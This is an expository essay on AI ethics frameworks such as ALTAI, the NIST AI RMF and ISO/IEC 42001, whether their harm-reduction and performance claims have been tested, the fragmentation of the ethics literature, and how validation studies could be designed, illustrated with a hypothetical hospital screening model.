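# Empirical Validation of AI Ethics Frameworks and the Performance Cost of Their Safeguards

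## What an AI ethics framework asks for and what it promises

AI ethics concerns how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Governments, companies, standards bodies and international organisations have published hundreds of overlapping guidance documents on the subject, and most tell developers to make AI systems fair, safe, respectful of privacy and explainable. An organisation that adopts such a document expects its systems to do less harm as a result and still work well enough to be worth having. Both expectations are claims about cause and effect that researchers could test much as they test claims about a drug or a training programme, but they have seldom done so.

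The guidance exists because AI systems can harm people unintentionally. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (UK Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service, 2019) traces this harm to three sources: people use a system for something its designers never planned for, the designers overlook technical problems such as bias (systematic error against some group), or nobody thinks through how the system will affect people. Some projects therefore need far more care than others. A spam filter raises fewer ethical problems than a model that identifies vulnerable children.

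### Principles, frameworks, tools and safeguards

Writers on AI ethics use "principle", "guideline", "framework" and "tool" loosely. This matters for validation, because evidence about a checklist is not evidence about the document it is based on.

A *principle* is a value stated in general terms, such as fairness or privacy. A *framework* is a document or structure that sets out principles and how an organisation should act on them. A *responsible AI tool* is a practical instrument for carrying out part of a framework. Examples include checklists, documentation templates, and software that compares a model's errors across groups. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) write that frameworks cover the "what" and the "why", while tools cover the "how". They consider many frameworks too general to guide anyone's work, and some tools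 so narrow that passing them shows little. For example, a system that meets one technical definition of fairness before launch may still be unfair in use.

A *safeguard* is a concrete change to a model, its data or its use that is meant to satisfy a principle. A *measure* is a procedure for quantifying how far a system satisfies a principle, and a *criterion* is the threshold that separates a pass from a fail on that measure.

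Tools and safeguards are easy to confuse. The four-fifths rule, which Kuehnert and colleagues count among the very concrete tools, comes from US guidance on discrimination in hiring. An employer divides one group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and treats a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. If a company hires 30% of its male applicants and 20% of its female applicants, the ratio is 0.67, which is below the threshold. The rule provides a measure (the ratio) and a criterion (0.8), but it isn't a safeguard because applying it doesn't change how the company hires.

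### Four well-known documents

The European Commission appointed a group of outside experts to write the best-known European framework, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). A public draft had drawn more than 500 comments. In the final text, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, which the group spells out as seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
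- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Volunteers tried out an early checklist in the second half of 2019, and the group published the finished version the next year as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020). Neither document is law, unlike the EU's later AI Act. The instructions for the checklist's web version, the Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, include a disclaimer that the experts do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the seven requirements.

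The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. The framework names seven qualities of a trustworthy system. The system should work reliably, be safe, withstand attacks and faults, produce outputs people can understand, protect privacy and treat people fairly, and its makers should be open about it and accountable for it. Organisations work towards these qualities through four functions. They "govern" by setting responsibilities and policy throughout the organisation. For a particular system, they then "map" the context and the risks, "measure" the risks and "manage" them. NIST intends the framework for voluntary use in any sector. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a 2024 supplement for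 generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

The American text is also changing. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. Researchers will have to check whether their findings about organisations that followed version 1.0 also hold for version 2.0.

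Unlike the other three documents, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard. Two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, published it in 2023. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work: who answers for what, which risks staff review, and what records they keep. It sets no level of accuracy or fairness that a model must reach. Adoption is voluntary, but a company can hire an auditor to certify that it conforms, and a customer can make the certificate a condition of doing business. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists reference documents for each quality that makes up responsible AI. ISO/IEC 42001 appears under headings such as security, accountability and data stewardship, but not under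 fairness, privacy or explainability, each of which includes the other three documents.

The fourth document, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, primarily addresses governments. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021. It is not a treaty, so ignoring it does not in itself break international law. UNESCO also has a procedure for assessing how ready a country is to govern AI, with questions about its laws, infrastructure and education. According to Stanford HAI, most major AI-producing countries, including the United States and China, have not gone through it.

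None of the four, then, can by itself compel a company to change a model, but companies do pay attention to at least two of them. In a 2025 survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of organisations named ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence on their decisions about responsible AI, and 33% named the NIST framework. More named two EU laws, the General Data Protection Regulation (60%) and the AI Act (43%). The survey had no respondents from China. A firm could also truthfully name ISO/IEC 42001 as an influence without holding a certificate or having changed any system.

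### A hospital's screening model

To see what altering a system involves, suppose a hospital wants to catch a disease early. Its developers train a model, a program that picks up patterns from examples, on the records of past patients. The model gives each new patient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the hospital invites the patient for a scan if the score is above a threshold. The hospital has also adopted an ethics framework with three requirements: the model must treat groups of patients equally, it must protect patients' privacy, and doctors and patients must get an explanation when the model flags someone.

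The hospital first needs to know whether the model works. The developers keep the records of 10,000 patients out of training and use them as a *test set*, because a model can partly memorise its training examples and would then score misleadingly well on them. A *benchmark* is a test, usually a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, that many developers use to compare their models. The hospital is unlikely to find a ready-made benchmark for fairness because, as Stanford HAI point out, a fairness metric that works for a hiring tool may not suit clinical diagnosis.

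Suppose 500 of the 10,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 410 of them and misses the other 90, which are its *false negatives*. It also flags 475 healthy people, its *false positives*. *Accuracy* is the share of all cases the model gets right, here 9,435 out of 10,000, or 94.35%.

That sounds good until one considers a program that never flags anybody. It would be right about all 9,500 healthy patients, score 95%, and find no one. When a disease is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how many people are healthy. The experts behind the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* warn in a footnote that accuracy may be the wrong metric for some applications, and suggest watching false positives, false negatives and the F1 score as well. The F1 score combines two fractions, the share of ill patients whom the model flags and the share of flagged patients who are ill:

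F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

For the hospital's model this comes to about 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The program that flags nobody gets 0.

*Performance* means how well a model does its intended task by a stated metric, and the choice of metric can decide which of two models looks better. Measured performance also depends on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it, the model catches more ill patients and raises more false alarms, even though what the model has learned hasn't changed.

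### Fairness, from the sentence to the patient

The European guidelines turn the principle of fairness into a clause, "Unfair bias must be avoided". The hospital's developers cannot program that clause because it does not specify which differences between groups are unfair or how large a difference has to be before it matters.

The hospital turns to the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)*, which contains questions about whether it considered more than one definition of fairness, consulted the communities affected, and has metrics to test the definition it chose. The checklist doesn't supply the answers, so the hospital has to choose a definition itself. After some argument, it decides that patients who have the disease should have the same chance of being flagged by the model, whichever group they belong to. Its measure is the gap between groups in the *miss rate*, the percentage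 of ill patients whom the model fails to flag. Its criterion is a gap of at most five percentage points.

The developers now split the test set into a larger group A and a smaller group B. The last column gives the figures for group B after a change to the threshold.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 400 | 100 | 100 |
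| False negatives (miss rate) | 60 (15%) | 30 (30%) | 15 (15%) |
| False positives (share of healthy patients) | 380 (5%) | 95 (5%) | 190 (10%) |

The model fails at first because it misses 30% of the ill patients in group B and 15% in group A, a gap of 15 percentage points. So far the hospital has read a framework, filled in a checklist and calculated this gap, but these steps have not yet helped any patient.

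As a safeguard, the developers lower the threshold for group B alone, which is quicker than collecting more records from that group and retraining the model. This closes the gap in miss rates, and the model passes. Before the change, healthy people in both groups had a 5% chance of a false alarm, but now those in group B have twice the chance of those in group A. A hospital that defined fairness as equal false alarm rates would have passed the original model and rejected the new one, so a pass means only that the model meets the chosen definition of fairness. Construct validity is the further question of whether a score captures what people mean by fairness at all.

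The last step is from a better score to better outcomes for patients. On the test set, the model now finds 15 more ill patients in group B. For actual patients to benefit, they have to receive the invitation, travel to the hospital, get a correct diagnosis from the scan and respond to treatment. If patients in group B live further away and half of them never come, much of the benefit is lost, but the score does not change. Earlier steps can also fail. A team can complete the checklist and ship the same model, or retrain the model and find that the gap is unchanged.

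The hospital's other two demands, privacy and explanation, lead to specific measures in a similar way. For privacy, the checklist offers measures such as encryption, pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) and data minimisation (holding no more personal data than the task requires). Privacy can conflict with fairness, because a hospital that deletes ethnicity from its records can no longer compare miss rates between ethnic groups. For explanation, software tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input, say age or a blood value, contributed to a particular risk score. The experts concede that an explanation is not always possible, and in such cases they accept substitutes such as traceability and auditing. They also suggest continuously surveying users to see whether they understand the system's decisions, which, unlike most items on the list, requires developers to consult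 other people.

### The two promises

The first promise is that following the framework reduces harm. According to the European Commission's web page for the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the list "will help to ensure that users benefit from AI" without unnecessary risks. NIST is slightly more cautious, writing that AI systems with proper controls can mitigate inequitable outcomes and that managing risk will help to enhance trustworthiness.

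Managers' impressions partly support this. In the survey reported by Stanford HAI, 25% of respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. But the share of organisations that had any AI incident stayed at 8%, and among those the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Because the survey records opinions, it cannot show whether the policies failed, or whether firms with policies notice more incidents or use more AI.

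The second promise, usually implicit, is that the loss of performance is acceptable. The European experts put accuracy under one of their seven requirements and fairness and privacy under others, and NIST lists validity and reliability beside fairness, as though a developer could have them all. That is sometimes possible, but in other cases there is a *trade-off*, where no available option improves one quality without worsening another. Stanford HAI write that no framework exists for navigating trade-offs of this kind.

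The hospital's safeguard lowered accuracy from 94.35% to 93.55% but raised the share of ill patients the model detected from 82% to 85%, so whether performance rose or fell depends on the metric. The model detected 15 more ill patients and raised 95 more false alarms. Most doctors would probably accept that if the follow-up scan is quick and harmless, but they might not if the next step were a biopsy with a real risk of injury.

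## What "fragmented" means when said of the AI ethics literature

Researchers who review the AI ethics literature often call it fragmented, but they mean different things by the word. Some mean that too many organisations have published overlapping lists of principles, or that a single word such as fairness covers several different demands. Others mean that researchers have split into camps that rarely work together, or that studies measure such different things that nobody can combine their results. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and some matter more than others for finding out whether frameworks work.

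### How many documents, and how much they overlap

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84, of which 88% were released after 2016. They tagged the values in each document and grouped the tags under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | explainability, disclosure |
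| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | non-discrimination, diversity, redress, access |
| Non-maleficence (not doing harm) | 60 (71%) | safety, security, precaution |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 (49%) | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | consent, choice, empowerment |
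| Trust | 28 (33%) | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | social security, cohesion |

Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries in *Worldwide AI ethics* and identified 17 recurring principles. The most common ones resemble the earlier list, except that the top five includes a group they call reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appears in 78% of the documents. The most common principle was transparency in government documents (89.5%), reliability in company documents (87.5%) and fairness in those from civil society groups (88.2%).

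The increase from 11 principles to 17 reflects a different way of grouping values rather than growth. Corrêa and colleagues merged similar values and kept a category if it came up more than ten times and did not fit under another heading, so children's rights, labour rights, intellectual property and truthfulness each stayed separate. Other reviewers grouped values differently, which changed the counts. Solidarity appears in 7% of the documents in the table above, but Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, found it in 10 of 21. His choice of prominent international guidelines may explain part of the difference. He also counted inclusion with solidarity, whereas Jobin and colleagues put inclusion under fairness.

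### Whether the counts show agreement

Jobin and colleagues concluded that a global convergence was emerging around the five principles that appear in more than half of their 84 documents. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026), a review of 54 national and international declarations, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. It calls the approach to AI ethics fragmented because no principle appears in all 84.

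Requiring a value to appear in every guideline is a harsh test of agreement, because the documents differ so much in length. In Hagendorff's sample, Microsoft's principles are 75 words long, while a guideline from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, is more than 108,000. The absence of a value from Microsoft's list is weak evidence that the company rejects it.

But the counts can also exaggerate agreement. Some publishers are counted more than once. Hagendorff's 21 guidelines include three reports from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, and two editions of the IEEE document, and Jobin and colleagues also counted three AI Now reports and two IEEE editions. Hagendorff also noticed that the most common principles are the ones engineers already have technical fixes for, so organisations may have converged on what they know how to handle. The abstract of *Ethics Without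 Teeth?* reports "universal adoption" of fairness and privacy, at 100%, but this figure seems to count regions of the world rather than declarations. Only 75% of its European declarations include fairness, and 50% include privacy.

Even a perfect count would not show what the agreement is worth. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that agreement on high-level principles hides disagreement on substance. As *Ethics Without Teeth?* summarises his view, principles are meant to guide action but come with few specific recommendations, and they do not resolve the moral and political tensions in their key terms. On this view, organisations with opposed interests can all endorse fairness because doing so does not yet commit them to anything they would resist.

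### Fairness as a test case

The table's row for justice and fairness combines demands that have little to do with one another. Jobin and colleagues found that some publishers meant the removal of unwanted bias, while others meant respect for diversity, a right to challenge a decision, or fair access to AI and its benefits. Public bodies often added the effect on jobs. In examples given by Corrêa and colleagues, the non-profit Internet Society connects fairness with socio-economic opportunities for everyone, while the AI Forum of New Zealand takes it to mean that AI systems do not unjustly harm people.

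In the earlier hospital example, the screening model at first missed ill patients in group B twice as often as in group A. Under the New Zealand definition, those missed patients are a matter of fairness. The Internet Society's definition focuses on whether people in group B can get a scan at all. A third organisation might care most about whether a patient can appeal against a risk score. These demands differ but do not conflict, and the hospital could try to meet all of them.

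The conflict is real if one hospital wants equal miss rates and another wants equal false alarm rates, because lowering the threshold for group B satisfies only the first. Better definitions would help organisations that use one word for several demands, but not these two hospitals, which already understand each other and disagree about which error matters more.

Principles also conflict with each other. Jobin and colleagues point out that removing bias requires ever larger and more diverse datasets, which conflicts with giving people more control over their data to protect their privacy. Counting how often each principle appears cannot show which one takes priority when they conflict.

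This mostly supports Mittelstadt. Jobin and colleagues, who claimed convergence, had also reported that publishers differ in how they interpret the principles, why they think them important, whom they apply them to and how they would put them into practice. According to Corrêa and colleagues, only 2% of the documents in the larger sample contain practical tools for carrying out the principles, so most contain little about implementation to agree or disagree with.

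*Ethics Without Teeth?* tries to reconcile the two findings with an idea from Winston, a scholar of international norms, who describes such norms as clusters of problems, values and behaviours. A country can adopt its own combination, and other countries will accept it if it is close enough. One would then expect governments to share values but differ in what they do about them. This plausibly explains why the documents look as they do, but it gives no reason to think that following them would have similar effects, which anyone using convergence as evidence needs. One test would be to give the hospital's error rates to several organisations that endorse fairness and see whether they reach the same verdict.

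### Safety researchers and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for fragmentation in co-authorship, comparing AI safety researchers with AI ethics researchers. They describe safety researchers as working to keep capable systems robust and under control, often with catastrophic risks in mind. Ethics researchers work on present harms such as bias, and on who should be held accountable for them.

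The pair started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442. Each paper received a score:

score = safety keywords matched / (safety keywords matched + ethics keywords matched)

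Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, those that score 0 as pure ethics, and those in between as mixed. A paper that matches three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scores 0.75. This method classed 2,874 papers as pure safety, 2,959 as pure ethics and 609 as mixed. The sorting is odd in places, such as putting "explainability" on the safety list when most of the guidelines discussed above treat it as part of transparency.

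Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers together. They kept the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of links joined two people from the same group, a share called *homophily*. Of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the fields. If two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, about 50 of every 100 links would cross.

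The separation is therefore real, but the 83.1% figure needs some care. Roytburg and Miller describe it as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one side. That cannot be quite right, because anyone who shares a paper with a pure safety author has written at least one safety paper and so cannot be a pure ethics author. The 17 crossing links must involve people with mixed records, who make up 51% of the authors in the network, and the calculation seems to assign these people to one side or the other. The method itself also produces some of the clustering, because writing a safety paper together moves both authors towards the safety end of the scale.

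Roytburg and Miller's second finding is that a few authors connect the two fields. A chain of co-authors usually links a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and the best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains. The best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. Most of this concentration comes from some scientists having a great many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the shortest chains and the top 5% on 86.4%.

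Distances between researchers give a similarly mixed picture. About 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels were shuffled. For pairs of ethics researchers, the figure is 15.0%. On this measure, the ethics side is itself rather scattered, since its researchers are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

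The study leaves out journals, where much of the philosophy and law of AI appears, and people can read and use each other's work without writing a paper together. It is still decent evidence of a moderate divide at technical conferences. Roytburg and Miller believe that closing the divide would help either side reach better conclusions, but the study is not evidence for this.

### Whether fragmentation is a fault

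Some of the division may reflect different aims. Astrid Schomäcker of the University of Bayreuth and her colleagues think it too simple to ask whether AI ethics is useful, according to *AI Ethics Under Scrutiny* (2026), a summary of their argument by the German science news service idw. The name covers producing knowledge about the moral and social side of AI, passing that knowledge on, and applying it when people build and use systems. This work happens in research, education, system development and governance. Even if guidelines have little influence on developers, research or teaching may be more effective.

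Critics sometimes treat the failure of one part of AI ethics as the failure of the whole field. In *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022), Munn argues that ethical principles for AI are meaningless because people contest them, isolated because industry and technical education mostly ignore ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. His argument is about principles, although his title condemns AI ethics in general. Even if he is right about every published guideline, an ethics course for engineering students might still do some good. Ratti (2025) argues in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* that critics often judge one kind of AI ethics by the goals of another. Alpsancar (2023), in *What is AI Ethics?*, finds three practices within self-regulation alone: setting rules, following them during development, and checking compliance through boards and audits. Evaluating the written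 rules would therefore not show whether the audits work.

If AI ethics guidelines, teaching and auditing are treated as distinct activities, the failure of guidelines is not evidence for or against the other two. Teaching and auditing each still have to be tested by whether they achieve their own aims.

There is also an argument for variety in the principles themselves. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample, and no African or South American country produced any. Corrêa and colleagues found only one African document among their 200, though they suspect they missed others. Agreeing today on the existing overlap would mostly mean adopting what organisations in rich countries have written. Jobin and colleagues therefore want to harmonise guidelines without erasing moral and cultural differences. In a review of 232 publications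 and policy documents, Liapis, Fazakis and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, treat Islamic ethics and Ubuntu, a southern African tradition that stresses people's dependence on one another, as central rather than as additions to a Western list. Variety also helps researchers, because they would have no frameworks to compare if every organisation followed the same one.

The argument is weaker when the disagreement concerns what may be done to a particular person. Corrêa and colleagues take an example from an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues. They describe a 2018 Chinese white paper that allows for AI that gathers more information than people have consented to give, and an Indian government discussion paper that calls for the public to understand enough to consent effectively. A company with patients in both countries can respect both traditions in the abstract,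 but it must still decide whether to collect the extra data.

### Studies whose results do not add up

Researchers can still find out whether frameworks work despite these kinds of fragmentation. A researcher can test one document out of 200, state which meaning of fairness she is using, and never co-author a paper with anyone from the other camp. But if every study measured a different outcome, even a hundred careful studies could not be combined to answer the question.

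To find out whether a treatment works, medical researchers often carry out a *meta-analysis*. They average the effect sizes from several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The studies must have made similar comparisons and measured the same outcome. Corrêa and colleagues also call their survey a meta-analysis, but they counted documents, so they had no effects to average.

Even the surveys' counts cannot be combined directly. Jobin and colleagues put safety under non-maleficence, which appears in 71% of their documents. Corrêa and colleagues group it with reliability and trustworthiness, a category found in 78% of theirs. These figures therefore do not show whether support for safety rose between the surveys. Adding the samples to get 284 documents would count some documents twice. Someone could recode all of them with one set of categories, and Corrêa and colleagues have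 at least released their data, which they say earlier reviewers had not done in a usable form.

Recoding does not help as much when the studies measured different things. Liapis and colleagues sorted their 232 items by theme and sector to counter the fragmentation that earlier reviewers had complained of, and rated how heavily the literature on each sector deals with each theme. Because the ratings describe how much people have written, a hospital manager could learn from them that bias in health care has received a lot of attention, but not how much a given safeguard reduces missed diagnoses. The gap between safety and ethics research may be wider still. Roytburg and Miller write that the two fields share almost no empirical standards, since safety researchers attack a model to provoke failures and ethics researchers audit it for social bias. They measure co-authorship, but not this lack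 of shared standards.

Different aims justify some of these differences, since an ethics course and a privacy filter need different measures. But studies of the same kind of intervention could measure the same outcome without agreeing on a moral theory. For example, two communities can both report the number of false alarms even if they disagree about how bad a false alarm is.

Suppose two research teams study the same fairness checklist. The first gives it to 40 developers at a bank and asks them to rate their confidence in spotting bias from 1 to 7, before and after. The average rises from 4.0 to 4.8. The second team recruits 20 groups of developers building screening models for hospitals, gives the checklist to a random half of the groups, and tests the finished models. The gap in miss rates between patient groups averages 15 percentage points without the checklist and 9 with it.

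Both results look encouraging, but it makes no sense to average 0.8 points of confidence with 6 percentage points of missed diagnoses. Dividing each by how much it normally varies would put them on a common scale, but the average would still mix a feeling with an error rate. The bank study also had no comparison group, so its developers may have grown more confident for some other reason. Nor can the two studies contradict each other, because the bank's developers could still have felt more confident if the hospital models had shown no improvement.

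Now suppose a third team repeats the hospital experiment with 60 groups of developers and finds that the checklist narrows the gap by only 2 points. This result can be pooled with the earlier one. Weighting each study by its size gives a combined estimate of (20 × 6 + 60 × 2) / 80, or 3 percentage points, half the first hospital study's estimate.

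## What empirical validation of a framework would require

Researchers must agree on what they are testing before they can agree on an outcome to measure. "Validating" a framework can mean answering any of five questions, and good evidence on one may leave the others unanswered.

### Five questions about a framework

| Question | For the hospital and its screening model | What would help to answer it |
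|---|---|---|
| Are the values justified? | Should ill patients in both groups have the same chance of being flagged? | Moral argument, informed by facts |
| Does the framework cover the relevant harms? | Does it deal with patients who never turn up for the scan? | Comparing it with records of past harm |
| Can people use it? | Can the developers work out which error rates to compare? | Watching developers try |
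| Does it change what they do? | Do they adjust the model when they would otherwise have left it alone? | Comparing teams with and without it |
| Does it reduce harm? | Do fewer ill people in group B go undiagnosed? | Comparing patients' outcomes with and without it |

A framework cannot reduce the harm a model does unless developers can use it and change the model as a result. But developers may find a checklist easy to use and still change nothing, or they may work hard to correct an error that was hurting nobody.

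To study a framework's coverage, researchers could collect a few hundred reports of AI systems that hurt someone. For each report, reviewers would decide whether any item in the framework would have led a careful team to look for the problem. If they find no such item for 40% of the reports, the framework has a serious gap, however well people follow it. A perfect result would be less informative, because the collection cannot include harms that nobody has reported or that haven't happened yet.

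Measurement alone cannot show that the values are justified. A larger study could measure more precisely what the hospital gained and lost by lowering the threshold for group B, but it could not establish whether healthy people in group B should face twice the risk of a false alarm. Asking patients would help, but a majority vote wouldn't settle the question because group A is four times the size of group B.

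Evidence can support or undermine a value when people defend it as a means to something else. If the hospital requires explanations because they are meant to help doctors catch the model's mistakes, that defence fails when a trial finds that doctors catch no more mistakes with explanations than without them. The hospital might still keep the requirement because it believes it owes patients a reason for decisions about their health, but that is a moral claim and needs a moral argument.

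### Whether to rely on an untested framework

Someone who thinks that testing should come first could argue as follows:

1. Organisations rely on a framework because they expect it to reduce harm.
2. Whether it does so is a question of fact, which good intentions and sensible wording cannot settle.
3. Relying on a framework that doesn't work is damaging, because it uses up money and attention and gives people false reassurance.
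4. Researchers can test the framework first, and waiting for their results is less damaging than relying on something that may not work.

Therefore, nobody should rely on a framework until someone has shown that it is effective.

Critics can object to the first premise on the grounds that norms are not hypotheses. A hospital that asks patients for permission to use their records may think that using them without permission is wrong, even if nobody suffers from it. It isn't predicting that asking will improve patients' health.

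This is right about the duty, but a framework also prescribes a procedure, and researchers can test whether following it fulfils the duty. For example, a framework might tell the hospital to give each patient a four-page consent form. Researchers can find out whether the patients who sign it understand what they have agreed to. If most don't, the hospital is failing by its own standard.

The fourth premise is weaker when harms are rare or arrive late. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes are statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 28% per flight (at that risk, nine in a row would still happen one time in twenty). Likewise, if one AI project in 1,000 causes a disaster and a framework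 halves that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 projects with the framework and 47,000 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Casper and colleagues also worry about harms that are common but hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making hostile statements about a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with negative things in subtler ways. If only proven frameworks counted, organisations would tend to favour those that address the problem that is easier to measure.

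Researchers can get around some of this by testing an earlier step, such as whether teams using the framework find a fault planted in a model more often than teams without it. This wouldn't show that the framework prevents disasters, but a framework whose users miss planted faults is unlikely to prevent many. Researchers can also use modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical cases, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count as evidence alongside observed harms. They reason that the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to favour randomised trials as medicine does.

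That reasoning is persuasive about which future risks deserve attention, but less so about whether a checklist works. Researchers can test a checklist without a mature science of AI by giving it to some teams and not to others. They do need an outcome measure that people trust, and finding one is often the harder part.

Demands for proof can also serve people who want no action taken. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They compare this with recent statements about AI, including California governor Gavin Newsom's call for an approach based on empirical evidence when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. They warn readers not to judge everyone who makes such calls by a few quotations, and similar wording doesn't prove similar motives. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) points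 out that two US administrations with sharply different views of regulation both told federal agencies to base their decisions on evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish between rules that limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient, and rules that govern how developers work, like a law on nutrition labels. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban, but is a reason to hurry with rules on documentation, outside risk assessments and incident reports, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. Some complain that these would burden developers, but Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already publicly promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Others fear that the measures would lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information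 persuaded policymakers, and that evidence is meant to inform such decisions.

Casper and colleagues mainly criticize the demand for proof that AI is dangerous, whereas advocates of prior validation want proof that a remedy works. A person can be convinced of the danger and still doubt that a checklist will reduce it. Documentation rules are remedies too, and companies may comply with them without producing anything useful. Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, cite earlier research on how firms can turn impact assessments to their own advantage. Casper and colleagues expect scrutiny by courts and the public to keep companies honest, which is plausible but also needs testing.

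Still, a company could misuse the argument for prior validation to reject every framework as unproven, even though it hasn't proved that its current practices work either. If a framework takes two hours a month and makes the model no worse, adopting it while researchers study it makes more sense than waiting.

The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on what "rely" means. The argument gives a hospital little reason to stop following a framework if it still checks its model as carefully as before. It is much stronger against a hospital that checks less because it follows a framework, or a customer who accepts a certificate in place of test results. It is also strong when a framework would make the hospital use a less accurate model, since patients would be subject to the lower accuracy whether or not they got the framework's benefit.

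### Designing a study

Berman and colleagues separate three things that a study of a tool can establish. Most of the evaluations they reviewed looked at *usability*, which is how easily the intended users can apply the tool. *Efficacy* is whether the tool produces the desired outcome under ideal experimental conditions. They define *effectiveness* as the extent to which one can establish a causal relationship between the tool and the desired outcome in a given context, which combines the effect with the evidence for it. A clearer definition is that an effective framework causes the intended change in real conditions, whether or not anyone has shown this. Otherwise, a framework that nobody has tested can be called ineffective just because it hasn't been shown to be effective.

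In one of their examples, participants follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with new software. If they succeed, the software is probably usable, because they would do much the same at work. The session doesn't show whether the software changes the AI systems a company builds, since an employee who finds a problem still has to convince colleagues and a manager to fix it.

Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether a framework for medical AI is effective. The framework requires developers to compare a model's miss rates across patient groups before release and to fix large gaps.

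The ministry should begin with what Berman and colleagues call a *theory of change*, a chain of causal statements about how using a tool achieves its goal. Their example is a template for documenting datasets. If the people who create a dataset record its relevant characteristics, and developers read the record before choosing the data, then developers will train models only on suitable data. Writing this out makes it easier to see what else affects the result. The creators may not know which characteristics matter, and developers who have read the record may still use an unsuitable dataset if no other is available.

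The ministry's causal chain has more steps. Managers give developers time for the comparison, and the developers find gaps they would otherwise have overlooked. They fix the gaps, hospitals use the improved models, and fewer ill patients go undiagnosed. A study that measures each step can show which step fails. If teams find the gaps but release the models anyway, clearer instructions will not help much, but giving someone the authority to stop a release might.

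Next the ministry has to decide whether to assign the framework to individual developers, whole projects or whole firms. If it gives the framework to half the developers in a firm, they will talk to the other half, and the comparison group will end up using some of it. Assigning whole projects has the same problem when projects share staff. Assigning whole firms avoids most of this mixing, but the study then needs more projects.

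The firms without the framework form the comparison group and continue their usual practice. If the firms with the framework also receive a day of training and regular visits from researchers, they may improve just because of the attention. To control for this, the ministry can give the comparison firms a day of training on an unrelated subject, such as computer security. It can also promise them the framework after the study, which should make them more willing to take part.

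The ministry must fix the outcome before it sees any data. Here, a project passes if the gap in miss rates is at most five percentage points, which is the hospital's criterion. Without a fixed outcome, researchers could measure 20 things and report the one that looked best. If the framework had no effect and the 20 measures were independent, there would still be a 64% chance that at least one showed a "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Berman and colleagues point to the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers publicly register their hypotheses before an experiment.

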